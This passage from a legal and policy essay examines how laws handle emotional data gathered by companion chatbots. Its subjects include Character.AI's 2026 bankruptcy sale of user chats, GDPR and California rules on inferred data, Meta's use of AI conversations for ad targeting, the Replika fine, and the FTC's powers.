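Alerting parents could make things worse for a teenager whose distress is caused by them. Other teenagers may stop confiding in a chatbot once they know it reports to their parents, and the chatbot would then miss the messages it is supposed to catch. The argument for an alert is much stronger when a child describes a plan to kill herself tonight than when software has inferred despair from her tone. A sensible law would let the response depend on the strength of the evidence.

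New York's rules for minors show the risk of limiting what chatbots may infer without considering safety. If a child mentions self-harm one day, the chatbot may not use that information the next, even to recognise a vaguer message as a warning. It also may not ask unprompted whether the child is all right. The text has no exception for emergencies, although the attorney general can issue regulations and might provide some guidance. A company that operates in both New York and California must follow these limits in New York while alerting parents to threats of self-harm in California.

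Allowing the inference but restricting its reuse would serve both aims better. Article 48's rule on age checks is a model. Companies may use the information they collect only to determine whether someone is a minor, and must then delete it immediately. A law could similarly let a company use an inference of distress only to help the user. The company could not use it to time offers, set prices, prolong conversations or choose advertisements, or pass it to an employer or insurer. The GDPR already restricts reusing personal data for incompatible purposes, but a specific ban would leave companies less room to argue that a subscription offer is compatible with support.

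Immediately deleting data about a user's distress would go too far. If a user dies, her family may need to know what the chatbot detected and how it responded, and deletion could let the company escape liability by erasing the evidence. A reasonable compromise would be for the company to keep a sealed record for a fixed period and open it only for the user, a court or an auditor. Totals are often enough for public oversight. SB 243 requires operators to report how many crisis referrals they made and forbids them to include personal information.

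Companies could object that the separation is artificial, since the same language model detects the distress and writes the next reply, and cannot easily keep the first from affecting the second. But the law could forbid sales offers for a set time after a conversation in which the system detected distress, without regulating what happens inside the model. Auditors could check compliance from outside by having simulated users send the assistant cheerful messages in one set of chats and desperate ones in another, then comparing how often it tried to sell them something.

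Such a rule would protect people in acute distress more reliably than the user whose mood is low on Sundays, because the assistant might never flag her. Protecting her requires a wider ban on timing sales to any inferred low mood, which the same test could enforce. The company also could not defend its record of her Sunday moods as a safety measure under the American laws, which require it to respond to signs of suicide and self-harm. It can do that without tracking how her mood varies by day of the week.

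## Chat records as emotional data: the Character.AI sale

Laws on companion chatbots mostly regulate a company while it runs its service. They protect users less when the company fails and their conversations pass to a new owner. Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters that they or other users create, put its platform up for sale in late 2026. Its records include emotional data collected without a sensor, in chats where people told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts.

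### From the bankruptcy to the auction

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). By then it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

The US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy office, raised concerns on 27 October, calling Character.AI's privacy policy "ambiguous" (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). The policy allowed personal information to be transferred if the company was sold. But when a user asked about privacy, the chatbot replied, "I won’t share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay." Character.AI had updated the policy on 1 July, while already looking for a buyer.

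Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for a sale, but Character.AI's draft contract included none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). On 14 November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed one day earlier, to open the bidding at $10 million. The judge accepted the choice on condition that Character.AI name the bidder's backer. The backer was the investment firm Octave Advisors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

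The contract the two companies signed on 16 November required a court order to transfer the chats without further consent. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, notes that Character.AI's assurances about consent and age checks would expire when the sale closed, and that the buyer promised no privacy or safety rules for the period afterwards.

On 23 November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject these terms. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) describes the proposed sale of conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered by minors. Each chat came with the user's profile and IP address, and with a risk score if Character.AI had flagged the user. The buyer could have ignored deletion requests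 and resold everything. The risk scores are inferred data, and if they reflect talk of self-harm, the company was offering to sell inferences it had drawn to protect people.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Under the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), adults' accounts and chat histories move to the buyer with the platform, but under-18 users' accounts and associated data do not. Disney bid $20 million for a separate technology licence, which excludes the chats. Character.AI denies that this is a sale to a "data buyer", on the grounds that the new owner will keep the service running and users will keep their characters.

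Leaving out minors' accounts is a real concession, but it works only if the company knows who is a minor. The data may still include chats from a 15-year-old who registered as an adult, or chats that a 19-year-old wrote at 17. The states had asked the court to protect users' chats "created when they were minors", according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The difference between excluding current minors' accounts and excluding all chats written by minors could affect many people, because Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025 (Giella (2026), in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*) and some of those users have since turned 18.

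The court had not ruled on the sale by 5 December. Judge Brendan Shannon was due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December, and the company hoped to close the deal around the end of the month. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) calls for a pause until the court knows how Character.AI built its models, which the buyer would also get. Removing children's chats from the sale does not remove whatever the models learned from them. But at the company's stated rate of loss, a one-month pause would use up about a third of the buyer's cash.

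### What bankruptcy law requires

US bankruptcy law protects customers' data mainly by holding a company to its own privacy policy. If the policy in force on the day the company files for bankruptcy prohibits it from giving personally identifiable information to outsiders, the company can sell that information only if the sale is consistent with the policy or a judge approves it after a hearing and the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman. To approve the sale, the judge must also find that nobody has shown it would break other laws.

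Congress added these rules in 2005 because of Toysmart, an online toy shop that had promised never to share its customers' data but tried to sell it when the company failed in 2000. The FTC sued, and the settlement allowed Toysmart to sell the data only together with the business, to a buyer that was in a related market and accepted the old privacy policy. *The Sale of Personally Identifiable Information in Bankruptcy* (2019) reports that courts still use these conditions as a template.

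An ombudsman advises the judge but cannot veto a sale. Under the provision that FindLaw reproduces, this advice can cover matters such as the privacy policy and what customers stand to lose. In the Character.AI case, the court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman at the states' urging, and the US Trustee selected the privacy expert Lucy Thompson, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's announcement, *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026).

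The weakness of these rules is that a company writes its own policy. A company that has always reserved the right to transfer data in a bankruptcy can argue that the sale is consistent with its policy, however intimate the data. The policy on the filing date is the one that counts, so a company in trouble also has a reason to rewrite it before filing. The US Trustee therefore wanted Character.AI to produce earlier versions and show how it had told users about the changes.

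The sale of the genetic testing company 23andMe shows how a judge may weigh these matters. In *23andMe Holding Co* (2025), the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri noted that earlier cases generally favour requiring a bankrupt seller to comply with state limits on transfers. Several states' genetic privacy laws required express consent for some transfers, and the ombudsman recommended seeking it from every customer. The court still approved the sale to a non-profit run by 23andMe's co-founder, which had agreed to keep the existing privacy policy, let customers delete their data and accept limits on later sales. About 1.9 million customers had already deleted their accounts during the bankruptcy.

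Character.AI's users have weaker legal protection than people whose DNA data is sold, because their states have no statute on chat records as specific as those on DNA. Judge Shannon could still impose duties on the buyer in his order, though the November contract let the buyer refuse obligations it had not agreed to.

### Which data laws reach typed conversations

Illinois's biometric act, the state neural data laws and the EU AI Act's limits on emotion recognition do not cover typed words, because typed words are neither biometric data nor a measurement of the nervous system. Yet a user who types "I have cried every night this month" has disclosed more than a brain-sensing headband could measure.

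General privacy and consumer protection laws do apply. Federal law prohibits companies from sharing personal information about children under 13 without a parent's verified permission. In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI's parent company under the state's general privacy law, in part for exploiting children's data (JD Supra's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot*). Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* calls this the first action by a state against an AI chatbot.

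Private plaintiffs have turned to wiretapping laws. In a survey of litigation against companies that deploy AI, Baker Botts (2026) counted 2 chatbot wiretap cases in 2021 and 30 in 2025. These laws fit cases where an outside vendor secretly recorded a user's chat, but they fit less well when the company that runs the chatbot keeps the messages, since it can say the user was writing to it.

### Inferences under the GDPR and California law

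The GDPR covers typed chats and the inferences a company draws from them. A company may process special categories of data, such as data about health, sexual orientation or political opinions, only with explicit consent or under another narrow exception.

In August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice extended these rules to data that reveal such facts indirectly. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and the state ethics commission published the declarations online, including partners' names. The court held in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* that a partner's name can disclose a person's sexual orientation, so publishing it counts as processing special category data even though the form never asked about orientation.

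Months of conversation with an AI companion will almost always indicate something about the user's health, beliefs or sex life. A company that stores the chats in the EU should therefore probably get explicit consent, even if it never analyses them. Solove's objection to broad categories applies here, because the same reasoning makes most email archives sensitive too. A low mood doesn't count as sensitive data unless it reveals something about the user's health.

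California's privacy act defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws to build a profile of a consumer's "psychological trends", attitudes or behaviour. In March 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that consumers can ask to see these inferences even if the business generated them internally. The right to delete is narrower. It covers information that the business collected from the consumer, so it may not cover inferences the business generated itself.

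The act has two other gaps that matter for chats. It treats the contents of a person's messages as sensitive unless the business is the intended recipient, and a chatbot company can argue that it is. It also does not count a transfer of data in a bankruptcy as a sale if the buyer takes control of the business and keeps using the data in line with the act. A Californian's request that Character.AI not sell her data therefore does not stop such a transfer, although the buyer has to honour the request afterwards.

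### Meta's advertisements and the Replika fine

A company can also profit from chats without selling them. Meta announced on 1 October 2025 that it would use people's typed and spoken conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and advertisements they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chatted about hiking might see advertisements for boots. The change took effect on 16 December 2025, but not in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Users could adjust their advertising settings, but they could opt out altogether only by not talking to the AI.

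Meta said it would not use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and some other sensitive topics to target advertisements. Mood is not among those topics. A user who mentions depression is presumably discussing her health, but it is less clear how Meta would classify a complaint that Sundays are lonely. Meta also set this policy itself and can change it.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. It fined Luka €5 million in April 2025 and announced the decision that May. The authority found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for its processing, had given users an inadequate privacy notice and had no way of checking their age. It opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained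 the model behind Replika.

The authority did not have to show that Replika had inferred anyone's emotions or harmed them. That makes the GDPR easier to enforce against a chatbot than the AI Act's ban on manipulation. It also makes the decision a weaker limit on emotional profiling, because a company with a clear notice, a valid legal basis and an age check might keep much the same records.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

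The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices by most American companies, whatever type of data they use. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury.

The FTC has already applied these standards to emotional data in text. BetterHelp, an online therapy service, had promised to keep clients' health information private but shared some of it with companies such as Facebook for advertising. In 2023, it agreed to pay $7.8 million in refunds and to stop. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this kind, but it can seek an order to delete data, and it has made some companies delete models trained on improperly obtained data. The Consumer Federation of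 America raised that remedy in the Character.AI case, warning that advertising companies and data brokers could exploit the chats (Rijo (2026), in *What the therapist bot heard*).

A broken promise is easiest to prove when it appears in a privacy policy. Character.AI told users in its policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but the policy also allowed transfers if the company was sold. Its chatbots made much clearer promises. Jones recounts that a "therapist" character assured testers from two consumer groups that anything they shared would stay "just between you and me". The company could reply that its characters are fiction, which is a weak defence if it knew that people relied on such answers. No American court appears to have settled whether a chatbot's improvised promise binds its maker.

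In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots work, how the companies make money from engagement, and what they do with personal information from conversations. The FTC can demand such answers without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

The FTC's demands in 2026 were closer to enforcement. In October, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, October 2026, "FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents"). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, October 2026, "The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding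 AI safety probe"). None of these steps establishes a violation, and they cover more than the privacy of emotional conversations.

### The example assistant's memory

The assistant's long-term memory holds what the user has said and what the system has concluded about her. The law treats these differently.

| In the assistant's memory | GDPR | California's privacy act |
|---|---|---|
| Her message: "I started antidepressants in May" | Health data, which usually require explicit consent | She can see and delete it, and can limit some uses if the company analyses it for facts about her health |
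| The system's note: "lowest late on Sundays" | Personal data, and arguably health data | She can see it as part of her profile but may not be able to delete it |
| A gentler reply, with no note saved | Covered in principle, but hard for her to discover | No stored inference to show her |

In the example of the offer at home, the GDPR lets the user object to the use of her data for direct marketing, including related profiling, and the company must then stop. This right does not depend on how anyone classifies her mood. But she has to know about the profiling first, and if she asks for a copy of her data, the note might be buried among hundreds of others.

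In the United States, the FTC could call the timing unfair. Its policy accepts that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so 100,000 unwanted subscriptions might qualify when counted together. The European Commission, by contrast, requires significant harm to individuals under the AI Act. Users also cannot reasonably avoid a tactic they do not know about. But the company would answer that subscribers got what they paid for. The FTC would need evidence that the timing caused purchases people regretted.

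In the workplace report example, the GDPR applies even if the stress score comes only from typed messages. Employers can rarely rely on workers' consent, because workers cannot freely refuse, and the reasoning in the Budapest Bank decision would count against other justifications. The FTC would have its best case if the assistant promised confidentiality and then sent the score to an employer. If the terms of service clearly disclosed the reports, the FTC would have to argue unfairness rather than deception.

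Suppose the assistant's maker goes bankrupt after five years, having stored a note for each Sunday. The user's protection in a US court would depend first on what the privacy policy allowed on the filing date, and then on any conditions the judge imposed. A buyer that continued the service could acquire both the notes and the sales method. The user could delete her account before the sale closed, but she might hesitate because that would also erase the assistant's memory of everything else she had told it.
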